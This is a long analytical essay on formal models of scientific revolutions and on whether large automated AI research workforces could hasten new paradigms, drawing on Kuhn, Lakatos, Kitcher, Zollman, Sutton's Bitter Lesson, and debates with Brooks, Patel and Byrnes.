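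Several feedback loops connect these parts. Confident scientists spend more of their time on puzzles, so they make faster progress, which makes them more confident. They are also slower to recognise anomalies, and seeing few of them raises their confidence further. A successful paradigm attracts recruits, who solve more puzzles and attract others. In an opposing loop, some scientists leave ordinary puzzles as anomalies accumulate and try to resolve them, though never more than a quarter of those doing approved research.

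In the standard run, nearly every scientist has joined after about seventy years. Anomalies start to rise steeply around year 110. Confidence then erodes slowly at first, and the loops that built the paradigm up go into reverse. Scientists who doubt it solve fewer puzzles and notice more anomalies, which gives them more to doubt. Membership starts to fall only about fifty years after confidence does. Sterman counted a paradigm as finished when fewer than a tenth of scientists still held it, and compared several versions:

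| Version | Life of the paradigm (years) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 280 | 5,270 |
| Paradigm twice as strong | 445 | 10,350 |
| Anomalies easier to resolve | 345 | 6,370 |
| Four times as many anomalies tolerated | 345 | 6,210 |
| Confidence has no effect on noticing anomalies | about 130 | about 1,600 |
| Puzzles never get harder | no end | keeps growing |

The last version behaves like the small model above. Anomalies level off well below what scientists will tolerate, and the scientists come to regard the paradigm as absolute truth. In the standard run, puzzles get harder, which supplies both missing conditions. More puzzles go unsolved long enough to count as anomalies, and anomalies, which are always five times as hard as puzzles, take more and more labour to resolve. In the version where confidence does not affect perception, scientists go through paradigms in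 less than half the time but get less than a third as much out of each. Kuhn had argued that scientists' resistance to change is useful for this reason. This version is also relevant to automated researchers, who might be less attached to a theory than people are.

Sterman did not vary the size of the field, but his difficulty formula suggests what effect it would have. Solving S ordinary puzzles takes 2S + S²/400 person-years, or about 80,000 person-years for the 5,270 puzzles in the standard run. Ten times as many scientists could do that work in a tenth of the time. However, the model's scientists change their minds and switch sides at rates fixed per calendar year. Doubling a paradigm's strength lengthened normal science, but the paradigm's rise and collapse still took 125 years in total. Extra labour would therefore probably shorten normal science a great deal and the other phases much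 less, unless automated researchers also change sides faster than people do.

### Rivals at the wrong moment

The first model assumes that an alternative is always available and that confidence in it stays at 0.5, so it explains why scientists leave a paradigm but not where the next one comes from. Sterman and Wittenberg (1993), in *Self-Organization, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution*, added rival paradigms that appear by chance; a journal article on the model followed in 1999. Each year the chance of a new paradigm is

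p₁ × puzzle-solvers + p₂ × scientists working on anomalies + p₃ × scientists doing other things, such as reconsidering the paradigm's philosophy.

Following Kuhn, the model makes p₂ the largest and p₁ the smallest. A crisis therefore leads to more new paradigms, because it moves scientists from puzzles to anomalies. The model keeps the total number of scientists constant, but taken literally, its formula implies that a field with ten times as many scientists would produce about ten times as many new paradigms, even in quiet periods.

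Sterman and Wittenberg ran the model 57 times for 2,000 simulated years and analysed 1,026 new paradigms, of which 350 became dominant. Confidence in the old paradigm and the number of other newcomers strongly affected whether a new paradigm succeeded, while its own explanatory power had no statistically significant effect. If confidence in the old paradigm is 0.5, their fitted equation gives an average new paradigm an 89 per cent chance of success with no other newcomers, 65 per cent with one and 5 per cent with two. At the same level of confidence and with no other newcomers, quadrupling its explanatory power from 200 to 800, the highest value they allowed, raises its chance only from 87 to 91 per cent.

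In the model, small early leads decide the outcome. In one run, two paradigms appeared four years apart during the same crisis, and the later one had 13 per cent more explanatory potential. At one point they had equal numbers of followers, but the older paradigm's followers had solved more puzzles and were slightly more confident, so it drew more recruits and the better paradigm died out. This counts against the hope that a larger workforce gets better frameworks by producing more candidates, at least if the candidates arrive together. However, the model assumes strong bandwagon effects, and nobody has measured how strong they are in real science.

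How long a winning paradigm lasted also depended on when it appeared. Paradigms that appeared while confidence in the old one was still above about 0.8 attracted few scientists at first, and those few had time to work out the theory on easy puzzles before many others joined. When confidence had already fallen below about 0.4, a new paradigm attracted followers immediately. They applied the theory to difficult problems before they had agreed on its methods, anomalies multiplied, and even powerful paradigms collapsed early. A large automated workforce could rush into a promising framework in the same way. In Interconnects' *Deep Research, information vs. insight, and the nature of science*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert raises the related question of whether AI might make science progress faster than paradigms can form.

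### Patching without end

The main objection to the whole inference is that abundant labour can preserve an old paradigm. When an anomaly appears, automated researchers can try thousands of auxiliary hypotheses until one removes it, without tiring of the work as human researchers would. In the small model, this raises r. If r becomes ten times larger, the stock of anomalies settles at 5 instead of 50, and the community may never feel that anything is wrong.

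Sterman's results are a partial reply. When he made anomalies easier to resolve, the paradigm lasted 345 years instead of 280 but still fell, because each resolved anomaly added to the stock of solved puzzles and made the next puzzle harder. Letting scientists tolerate four times as many anomalies also added 65 years. But he reduced the relative difficulty of anomalies only from 5 to 2, and a thousandfold increase in the workforce might make them far easier to resolve than that.

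Kuhn replies in *The Response to Crisis* that the patches themselves weaken the paradigm. As competing repairs multiply during a crisis, scientists begin to doubt even old solutions. Copernicus complained that the astronomers of his day were like an artist who takes the hands, feet and head from different models and ends up with a monster. This reply works less well for automated researchers, which could record every patch in a shared database, check each against the others and settle on one version. The paradigm could then grow more complicated without splitting into rival versions. Kuhn's crisis also involves a loss of confidence among people, and it isn't obvious what would replace that among agents with no stake in the theory.

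The case of Mercury suggests a better reply. Astronomers thought of several patches, and each failed because it conflicted with something else they had measured precisely. A heavier Venus would have disturbed the Earth's orbit, Hall's exponent gave the wrong motion for the Moon, and Vulcan should have been visible through a telescope. With extra labour, scientists find more patches, but also more places where those patches can fail. Where a paradigm makes exact predictions about many connected things, most patches will fail. In a looser field, where scientists can adjust one part without affecting the others, they could go on patching for a very long time. A patch that survives may be correct, as Neptune was, and Lakatos would ask whether it had led astronomers to anything new.

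## The case that enough exploration finds the new framework

A third view holds that each alternative framework researchers try has a small chance of being the right one, so the date of the next revolution depends mainly on how many they try. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. He responds to people who say that language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. They think AGI is too far off to worry about because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but denies that it must therefore be too far off to worry about.

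He uses "paradigm" loosely. His two examples are the transformer, from 2017, and modern deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), which he dates to 2010.

### When the next advance might come

His estimate relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so he expects an equally large advance in about nine more. He expects an advance as large as deep learning in sixteen years.

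The rule follows from one assumption, that today is a random moment in the gap between two advances. Let u be the fraction of the gap that has already passed, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If t years have passed, the whole gap is t/u and the time left is t(1 − u)/u. This is at most x times t whenever u is at least 1/(1 + x), which has probability

1 − 1/(1 + x) = x/(1 + x).

For even odds, x is 1. For a 25 per cent chance, x is one third, which gives 3 years for the transformer and 5.3 for deep learning. Alexander's own figures are three and five years, so his arithmetic is right. The same formula also gives the later dates:

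| Chance that the advance has come | As large as the transformer | As large as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Anyone who accepts a 25 per cent chance by 2029 must also accept a 25 per cent chance of waiting beyond 2053. This estimate is enough for Alexander, who only wants to show that needing a new paradigm does not guarantee a long delay.

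The result depends heavily on the starting event. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967, and chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step before answering, in 2024. Counting from 2024 would give a 25 per cent chance of another such advance within eight months. In 1976, the rule would have given even odds of an advance as large as the perceptron by 1985, but on Alexander's dates the next one, deep learning, arrived in 2010. The rule gave a wait that long about a 21 per cent chance, so the delay doesn't refute it. But because the rule is compatible with an advance either by 1985 or as late as 2010, it is little help in predicting when one will come.

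### Harder finds and more researchers

The wait predicted by Lindy's law doesn't depend on the number of researchers. Scott Alexander argues that growth in a field's number of researchers usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant, even if the easy discoveries are made first and each new paradigm is harder to find than the last. Because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems will add to it, he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait for the next paradigm.

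A simple model shows when this works. Suppose each advance takes d times as much labour as the one before, and the workforce grows at a steady rate g. The total labour done then grows roughly as e^(gt), while the total needed for n advances grows roughly as dⁿ. In the long run, the time between advances is therefore

(ln d)/g.

Advances come at a constant pace whenever the workforce grows at a steady rate, so that rate doesn't have to match the rate at which difficulty rises. If each advance takes twice as much work as the last, a workforce growing at 5 per cent a year produces an advance about every 14 years, and a workforce growing at 50 per cent a year produces one about every 17 months.

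A single jump in labour speeds up advances only temporarily. If today's workforce would need 14 years for the next advance, and each advance takes twice as much labour as the last, a workforce a thousand times larger would in theory need five days, though no real laboratory could work that fast. If the workforce then stopped growing, the tenth advance would take seven years and the eleventh would take 14, as long as the next one would have taken before the jump. The jump therefore speeds up ten advances, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. If each advance took ten times as much labour as the last, it would speed up only three. Nobody knows the value of d for new frameworks.

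The model leaves out one advantage of automated researchers. A human field tends to recruit its ablest people first, so its average ability falls as it grows, which does not happen with copies of one AI system. But the extra labour has to go into looking for alternatives, and Alexander himself says AI companies will not risk pursuing new paradigms while larger language models keep improving. If progress stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try out proposals they already have. They could then scale up a good one quickly, because they already own the computing power that took years to build after 2017. Until progress stops, though, a thousand times as many automated researchers might spend nearly all their time on the existing paradigm.

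### Hedging between theories

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that when the odds between two theories are close, a well-run community has some scientists working on each. He imagines that at noon on 23 April 1787 an experiment by Lavoisier moved the odds between the phlogiston theory and the new chemistry from 51–49 to 49–51. If every chemist simply followed the evidence, all of them would have worked on phlogiston that morning and switched to the new chemistry as soon as they heard the news. Copies of one AI model that see the same evidence could easily all pick the same theory in this way.

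He thinks it can be worth keeping a minority of scientists working even on a theory that looks much worse. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no available force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway, and geologists later accepted that continents move.

Kitcher works out the best division for N researchers who can use either of two methods to find the structure of a molecule. With n researchers, method i succeeds with probability

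pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)),

where pᵢ is the highest chance the method can ever have and k measures how quickly extra people help. He assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. The best number to put on the more promising method is then

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k,

and the community should divide as soon as kN exceeds ln p₁ − ln p₂. A large enough workforce should therefore always hedge. For illustration, take a leading method with a ceiling of 60 per cent, a rival with a ceiling of 10 per cent, and k = 0.01:

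| Researchers | Best division (leader / rival) | Chance with all on the leader | Chance with the best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 / 0 | 38% | 38% |
| 300 | 240 / 60 | 57% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 590 / 410 | 60% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 5,090 / 4,910 | 60% | 70% |

If all researchers work on the leading method, increasing their number from 1,000 to 10,000 adds almost nothing to the chance of success. Moving some of them to the rival method adds ten percentage points, even though the rival is only a sixth as promising.

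Real scientists have no central planner to divide them among methods, but Kitcher shows that ambition can partly replace one. If a prize goes to someone who used the successful method, a researcher may prefer a poor method with few competitors. In the example with 10,000 researchers, about 1,430 would choose the rival method, bringing the community's chance of success close to 70 per cent. This can fail if a method needs many people before it produces anything, because nobody gains by switching alone. In a very large community, everyone may then stay with the leading method. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory whose head can move a whole group at once. A company running automated researchers could do that with a single instruction, though it could just as easily assign them all to the leading method.

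### Searchers on a landscape

Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon doubted that prizes work so well. According to Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, slightly weakening two assumptions in models like Kitcher's leads to quite different behaviour. Kitcher's researchers know each method's prospects in advance. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), Weisberg and Muldoon instead simulated scientists exploring a map they could not see. The map was a 101-by-101 grid, and each square stood for one approach to a topic, a combination of question, instruments, methods and background theory. A square's height represented the importance of what that approach would reveal. Most of the map was flat, with two hills.

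"Controls" moved uphill and ignored one another. "Followers" preferred squares that others had already visited, while "mavericks" avoided them. Ten mavericks found both peaks in an average of 80 steps, while ten controls took about 6,000 when they succeeded. Even in groups of 200, followers found both peaks in only 12 per cent of runs. Adding a few mavericks to a large group of followers also seemed to make the followers more productive.

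Much of this came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, read the code and found that controls on flat ground stood still 98 per cent of the time. Followers on their own moved back and forth between two squares for ever, because the program told them to move to a visited square if it was at least as good as their own, when it should have said better. With these rules corrected, the results were:

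| Strategy | Ten searchers: runs that found both peaks | Ten searchers: average steps | 200 searchers: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 100% | 107 | 33 |
| Followers | 79% | 123 | 43 |
| Mavericks | 75% | 121 | 49 |

The mavericks lost their lead and no longer helped the followers. Adding scientists still helped, but twenty times as many controls found the peaks only about three times sooner, since someone still has to walk up each hill. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the original results in another programming language, but found that small changes to the scientists' rules matter. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) built a different landscape with rules she considered more plausible, and did find that combining explorers with followers helps, with one restriction. The value of mavericks therefore depends on details of the models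 that nobody has checked against real science.

The hills in this model are also smooth, so anyone who reaches the bottom of one can climb it. Replacing a framework is harder because its parts depend on one another. A moving Earth made little sense to someone who kept Aristotle's account of why things fall. Alexander and colleagues simulated scientists who each accepted or rejected up to 96 propositions, changing one at a time and keeping any change that raised their overall score. When the value of each belief depended on two others, the average final score was 0.71 out of 1. When it depended on all the others, the average was 0.58, against 0.50 for random guessing. Letting scientists copy one another's successful changes did not help in either case, because a change that suits one set of beliefs may spoil another. In the harder case, scores varied so little that the best of a thousand independent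 scientists would probably reach only about 0.61. More labour of this kind is a poor way to find a framework if many beliefs must change together before anything improves.

### When less communication helps

Hedging only works if somebody stays with the less popular theory for long enough. In Zollman's model, from *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), a community is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' results. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works in 50 per cent of cases. The new one works in 50.1 per cent, but the doctors think the figure is equally likely to be 49.9. Each doctor prescribes the drug she believes is better, then revises her belief using her own results and those of her contacts.

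Doctors learn about a new drug only while some of them are prescribing it. If every doctor sees every result, a run of bad luck can persuade them all to stop, and they then get no further evidence that could change their minds. When doctors have fewer contacts, some miss the bad results, keep prescribing the drug and may eventually persuade the others to return to it. The community then takes longer to agree but is more often right.

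*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) begins with the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers, which doctors almost universally dropped after a study by a physician named Palmer failed to find the bacteria. Decades later, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that bacteria do cause most ulcers, and they won a Nobel Prize in 2005. If news of Palmer's study had spread more slowly, some researchers might have kept working on the theory. Zollman finds that stubbornness can have the same effect, because scientists with extreme initial beliefs are slow to give them up. But if scientists are both stubborn and poorly informed, they never agree.

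Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with groups of 4 to 100 researchers and a much wider range of drugs and sample sizes. Restricting communication helped noticeably only when there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time, and the two options were almost equally good. Otherwise it just slowed everyone down, since larger differences take far less data to detect. Telling a 50.1 per cent success rate from 50 per cent with reasonable confidence takes about a million trials, while telling 51 per cent from 50 takes about ten thousand.

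A huge automated workforce with plenty of data would usually fall outside that narrow range, but it might fall inside it where experiments are slow, because even a million agents would have only the same few results to interpret. Keeping agents apart would not remove the shared blind spots that worry Jeannot. Removing those would require agents that differ in training or method.

Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment that offers some evidence from people too. Groups whose members saw one another's answers explored too little, though everyone benefited when one member found a good answer. Groups whose members saw the answers only every third round explored more and still copied good solutions. An operator could easily set a similar schedule for automated researchers. Such a schedule would matter more if AI tools narrow the range of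 topics scientists study, as some measurements suggest.

### A search needs a space

All these models assume that the possibilities are given in advance. Kitcher's chemists choose between two known methods and can recognise the right answer when they see it, and Zollman's doctors already have both drugs. Weisberg and Muldoon say that all their simulated scientists are doing normal science. A search needs a set of possibilities to look through, and a new framework may lie outside any set that the old one can describe. For example, OpenAI recently gave thousands of AI agents an existing atlas of gene disruptions in the mouse brain. Each agent studied one disruption from this ready-made list and proposed explanations, and the agents found new leads.

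Sometimes someone has already proposed the new framework. Most scientists ignored continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers for decades, and Scott Alexander thinks AI companies have a stock of untried proposals. The search view holds up well in these cases, because the idea lacks people to work on it.

A defender of the search view can argue that a large enough search space contains every theory, including those nobody has proposed, because any theory a scientist can write down is a string of symbols and a computer can generate strings. But such a space is too large to search exhaustively. Even 96 propositions, each either accepted or rejected, allow about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations, and a thousand times the labour would let researchers add only about ten propositions to the set and still check every combination in the same time. They would need good judgement about where to look, which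 more labour does not supply by itself.

Changing how the searchers describe the space is more promising. Alexander and colleagues mention a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which each problem solver has its own language for describing the same possibilities. Ideas that are far apart in one language may be close in another, so a searcher stuck in the first may find an easy next step in the second. Prout's followers were stuck this way while they thought only of chemical separation, and the way out came from physics. AI systems trained on many fields may be able to change languages more often than a human specialist. However, Hong and Page still chose the possibilities and the score in advance.

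Somebody must also develop a candidate framework far enough to judge it. In *The Denario project*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) expect their AI research assistant to explore many possibilities superficially while people study the most promising ones in depth. That works if good ideas look promising early, but Young's wave theory of light might well have failed a quick trial before Fresnel developed it.

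## The case that search and learning is the lasting paradigm

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander treats deep learning and the transformer as separate paradigms and asks when the next one will come. Others see both as part of a single paradigm and think machine learning needs no further revolution. They expect AI researchers to keep replacing architectures and training methods, but always with general methods that improve as computing power grows.

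*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of this view. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin, because the cost of computing kept falling exponentially. The available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so adding expert knowledge may be the only way to improve a program in that time, but over a slightly longer period it grows enormously. Suppose expert knowledge improves a program as much as 30 times the computing power would. If the power a laboratory can afford doubles every two years, a general method without that knowledge catches up in about ten years.

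Sutton has four main examples:

| Field | What researchers built in | What eventually did better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The special structure of the game | Massive, deep search |
| Go | Features of the game that reduce the need for search | Search combined with learning from self-play |
| Speech recognition | Words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract | Statistical models, and later deep learning |
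| Computer vision | Edges, cylinder-like shapes and hand-designed image features | Deep neural networks |

In each field, he says, the built-in knowledge helped at first, and researchers enjoyed seeing their own understanding at work. Then progress levelled off, and that knowledge got in the way of the methods that later succeeded. When a search program beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many computer-chess researchers protested that brute force was not a general strategy or the way people played.

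Djajadikerta describes an early attempt to automate discovery that fits the pattern. In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician, a program that combined and varied simple ideas and kept the results that seemed interesting. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. But many of its discoveries were already implicit in the way Lenat wrote mathematics into the program. Sutton wants AI agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

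### A hard core with a very wide belt

Sutton does not use Lakatos's terms, but they suit his argument. The hard core is the claim that the best systems will, in the long run, get their abilities from search and learning on as much computing power as possible. Search means trying many possibilities and comparing the results, and learning means adjusting the system in response to data or experience. The protective belt contains nearly everything that AI researchers argue about, including these changes:

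- Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position in an image.
- Transformers learn which parts of the input to combine with which.
- In pretraining, a network learns to predict a huge body of text before anyone trains it for particular tasks.
- In reinforcement learning on reasoning, a model works through a problem in steps and earns a reward if its answer is right.

When a learned system fails, members of the programme blame its architecture, data or size rather than conclude that they should have written the knowledge in by hand. Their positive heuristic is to find something that people still supply and get the system to learn it instead. AlphaGo, for example, began with human games, while its successor AlphaZero began with only the rules and became stronger. Even the learning rule can change. In an interview reported in One Percent Rule's *DeepMind built an AI that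 invents*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, said that his colleagues had used reinforcement learning to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, which outperformed all the human-designed ones.

Automated researchers could therefore change almost everything in machine learning except its core of search and learning. They could try thousands of architectures, training objectives and learning rules, and keep whatever worked best. Wolf's objection that such systems never question what they have learned would matter much less, because nobody would need them to question the core. This applies only to AI research. Physics or biology might still need new frameworks, and a better learning algorithm would help there only if it could also tell a good framework from a bad one.

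The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a difficulty with this picture in the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. Sutton's lesson compares computing power, which grows exponentially, with expert labour, which doesn't, but the number of automated researchers could grow as fast as computing power. It might then be worthwhile to have millions of them build specialised knowledge into programs by hand. In the illustration above, the experts' 30-fold advantage might never run out, because they would keep adding to it.

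Sutton was unimpressed, arguing that AI systems that are not already superhuman will not pass on superhuman knowledge, and that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo precisely by doing without such help. But he also called the bitter lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", which need not hold for the next seventy years. That is a large concession if scaled-up normal science changes the conditions under which the lesson held.

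### The human part of the design

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that people had put a great deal of ingenuity into the systems that Sutton credits to computing power. His first example is convolutional networks. Their designers knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, so they made the network use the same filter everywhere. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, connecting every pixel to every unit in an equally large layer takes 100 million adjustable weights, while a three-by-three filter takes nine. Brooks says that making a network learn that objects can appear anywhere would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

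Brooks also describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different kinds of light. Tens of millions of training images had not given the network this ability. Researchers could add more images and labels, but Brooks says people would then be building in the same knowledge by another route. He calls it "sleight of hand" to ignore that work. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, takes Brooks's point to be that none of the famous successes came from search and learning alone.

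Brooks is right about the amount of human work, but Sutton had already acknowledged that modern vision networks use convolution and a few other built-in assumptions. Sutton objected to building in what people know about the world, such as how to think about space or objects. Convolution, however, does express something people know about space. One reader of Brooks's post made a more useful distinction, saying that good built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones.

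In 2020, researchers at Google replaced convolution in a vision model with a transformer that received each image as a row of small patches. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. The human assumption built into convolution helped when data was scarce and became a handicap when there was more of it, as Sutton would expect. Brooks would point out that people still chose the patches, the transformer and the labels.

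Brooks also wanted researchers to count all the resources a method uses. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, he said, compared with 20 for a human brain, and some computer architects were reporting that computation on a single chip was doubling every twenty years instead of every year. AI companies have since got round this slowdown largely by buying many more chips. But Sutton's explanation relied on computation getting cheaper, and a company can't keep multiplying its spending indefinitely.

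### Language models and the era of experience

In the interview with Patel, Sutton doubted that large language models follow *The Bitter Lesson*, though many people cite it as a reason to build larger ones. He said the models use massive computing power but also build in lots of human knowledge, and that they will run into the limits of the internet's text. He thinks a system should learn by trying things and seeing what happens. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, and in normal use it gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing.

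Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, set out the alternative. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs cannot be in that data anyway. Their agents would differ from today's in four ways:

- They would learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, instead of from short conversations.
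- They would act on the world and observe it directly, for example by running a telescope or a robotic arm.
- Their rewards would be measured results, such as the strength of a new material, instead of an expert's opinion of a proposal.
- They would plan by predicting what their actions will cause, and might reason in ways unlike human thought.

Silver and Sutton's third point answers part of Djajadikerta's objection to scoring ideas by their agreement with existing science. An agent rewarded for results can learn from a good proposal that experts would have marked down. Silver and Sutton imagine models trained on the human thought of other periods. One from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by experiment, and Silver and Sutton argue that an agent must do the same or remain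 "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

Experiments would help, but choosing the reward is still hard. An agent can use a strength test to find out which of two materials is stronger, but it has no such test for choosing between two theories that both fit the known results. Silver and Sutton add that experience in the physical world takes time.

Patel accepts that future systems will learn mostly from experience, but sees no reason why they shouldn't start from a language model. A model that has read human text gets some answers right from the start, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. Sutton replied that researchers could have started with human knowledge in every earlier case, and that in practice this always turned out badly. He speculated that people get psychologically locked into the human-knowledge approach.

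The evidence that a human starting point always does harm is mixed. AlphaZero supports Sutton, but the first example in his paper with Silver is AlphaProof, which earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof checker. Sutton told Patel that mathematics is different because its consequences can be computed, while the physical world has to be explored. That may be so, but an exception for mathematics makes the claim harder to defend.

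Silver and Sutton also make it harder to see the history as one uninterrupted programme. They divide it into eras of simulation, human data and experience, under the heading "dominant AI paradigms", and call the move to experience a paradigm shift. In the first era, agents mastered games such as Go and backgammon inside simulators. Researchers then largely dropped that approach for language models, which could do far more kinds of task but did not discover their own knowledge as AlphaZero had. The switch to language models resembles a Kuhn loss, and it also changed the standard of success from winning a game to pleasing a human judge. In Lakatos's terms the core survived, because both approaches learn, but a follower of Kuhn could reasonably count two paradigms.

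### What could count against it

Sutton says it will be another instance of the bitter lesson if systems that learn from experience overtake language models. But if language models stay ahead, their developers can say they won by scaling up learning. The paradigm's core fits both outcomes, so it does not help anyone predict which will happen.

The claim would be wrong if programs full of expert rules stayed ahead of learned ones in field after field while computing power kept growing. But Sutton sets no deadline, and the cases he cites took decades. In 1985, someone who favored search in Go could have answered every result supporting hand-built programs by saying it was too early to judge.

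"Search" can also be defined too broadly. A researcher who tries one architecture after another is searching, and so, in a sense, was evolution when it produced the brain. If those count as search, Brooks's examples of human design can be used to support Sutton, and the claim that search and learning is the lasting paradigm excludes almost nothing. The claim is testable only if "search and learning" refers to what the system itself does with its computing power.

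Most current rivals to language models would not test the core, because they learn too. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is developing one called JEPA. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, it would predict a compressed, more abstract version of its data instead of each word or pixel. Sutton thinks language models also lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use. If a solution can be added to language models, it will repair the protective belt and leave the core unchanged. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

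Sutton's forecast that learning from experience will overtake learning from human text is much more useful than the core itself by Lakatos's test of new predictions, because the forecast could fail. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computing power and general methods keep winning, but asks for what range of problems this holds, and suggests that the tools for problems outside that range may yield a different bitter lesson. Sutton's four cases all have a fairly clear measure of success, which new scientific frameworks lack.

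### An undiscovered brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a change that would test the core more severely. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks superintelligence will come from a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet.

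Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. In his view, it more or less runs a single learning algorithm, which starts out random and repeats across about 100 million similar units. The genome that specifies it is small, and humans later used the same design that evolved on the African savannah to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how it works, despite decades of research. Critics object that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm, but Byrnes answers that some elegant ideas take a long time to find. For example, researchers were confused about causal inference for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework.

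The content of Byrnes's alternative would confirm the core. It is a general learning method, and Shapira's *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* describes it as based on actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system chooses actions and another learns to predict how well things will go. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes agrees with them that powerful AI will have more in common with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, than with language models. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, he compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and his new paradigm to AlphaGo itself, which is one of the successes that Sutton's lesson is based on.

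Yet Byrnes rejects Sutton's account of where breakthroughs come from. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train an AI system to human level from scratch, with a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. Such an advance would come mostly from understanding how to learn, and not much from the vast growth in computing power. It would fit Sutton's claim that successful systems learn for themselves, but it would make his claim that only computing power matters in the long run look badly wrong.

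One critic in the comments doubts that the break would be so sharp. He expects weaker versions of the new algorithm to appear first, which would need large clusters of chips and work in combination with language models. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research. In his view, the new method would arrive much as the transformer did, by gradually improving existing systems. Byrnes replies that the cortex's algorithm is the important ingredient, and that researchers already know about the other parts of the brain that they might borrow.

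Their disagreement affects how much extra labour could help. If the critic is right, automated researchers could reach the new method by improving one component after another. Byrnes thinks language models will help find it only in the way that earlier tools, such as software libraries and search engines, have helped. He estimates that once the method does anything impressive, superintelligence will be between 0 and 30 person-years of work away. A thousand automated researchers could in principle do 30 person-years of work in eleven days, but only after the method had been discovered.

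## What counts as a paradigm shift in machine learning

If somebody discovers the algorithm that Byrnes expects, Byrnes will call it a new paradigm, while Sutton could call it one more general learning method. Both could be right, because people use "paradigm" for frameworks of very different sizes. Kuhn did too. In *The Nature of a Paradigm* (1970), Margaret Masterman counted at least 21 senses of the word in his book.

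### From 21 senses to two

Masterman worked at the Cambridge Language Research Unit and wrote from the standpoint of someone doing computer science. Her count grew out of a subject index to Kuhn's book, compiled while she was in hospital with hepatitis. On her list a paradigm can be a recognised achievement, a textbook, an analogy, a source of tools, a set of political institutions or a new way of seeing. She sorted the senses into three groups:

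- Metaphysical paradigms are beliefs about what the world contains and ways of seeing it.
- Sociological paradigms are sets of scientific habits that grow up around an accepted achievement.
- Construct paradigms are concrete things that scientists solve puzzles with, such as a textbook or an instrument.

Masterman's essay appeared in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, which Lakatos edited with Alan Musgrave. She admired Kuhn and complained that his philosophical critics had attacked only the metaphysical sense of "paradigm". She valued his idea that a paradigm can guide research before there is any theory. That describes much of machine learning, where researchers have often copied network designs that worked without being able to explain why.

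According to Kindi's *Kuhn's Paradigms*, James Conant, a former president of Harvard, warned Kuhn in 1961 that people might dismiss him for using the word "paradigm" as "a magic verbal wand to explain everything".

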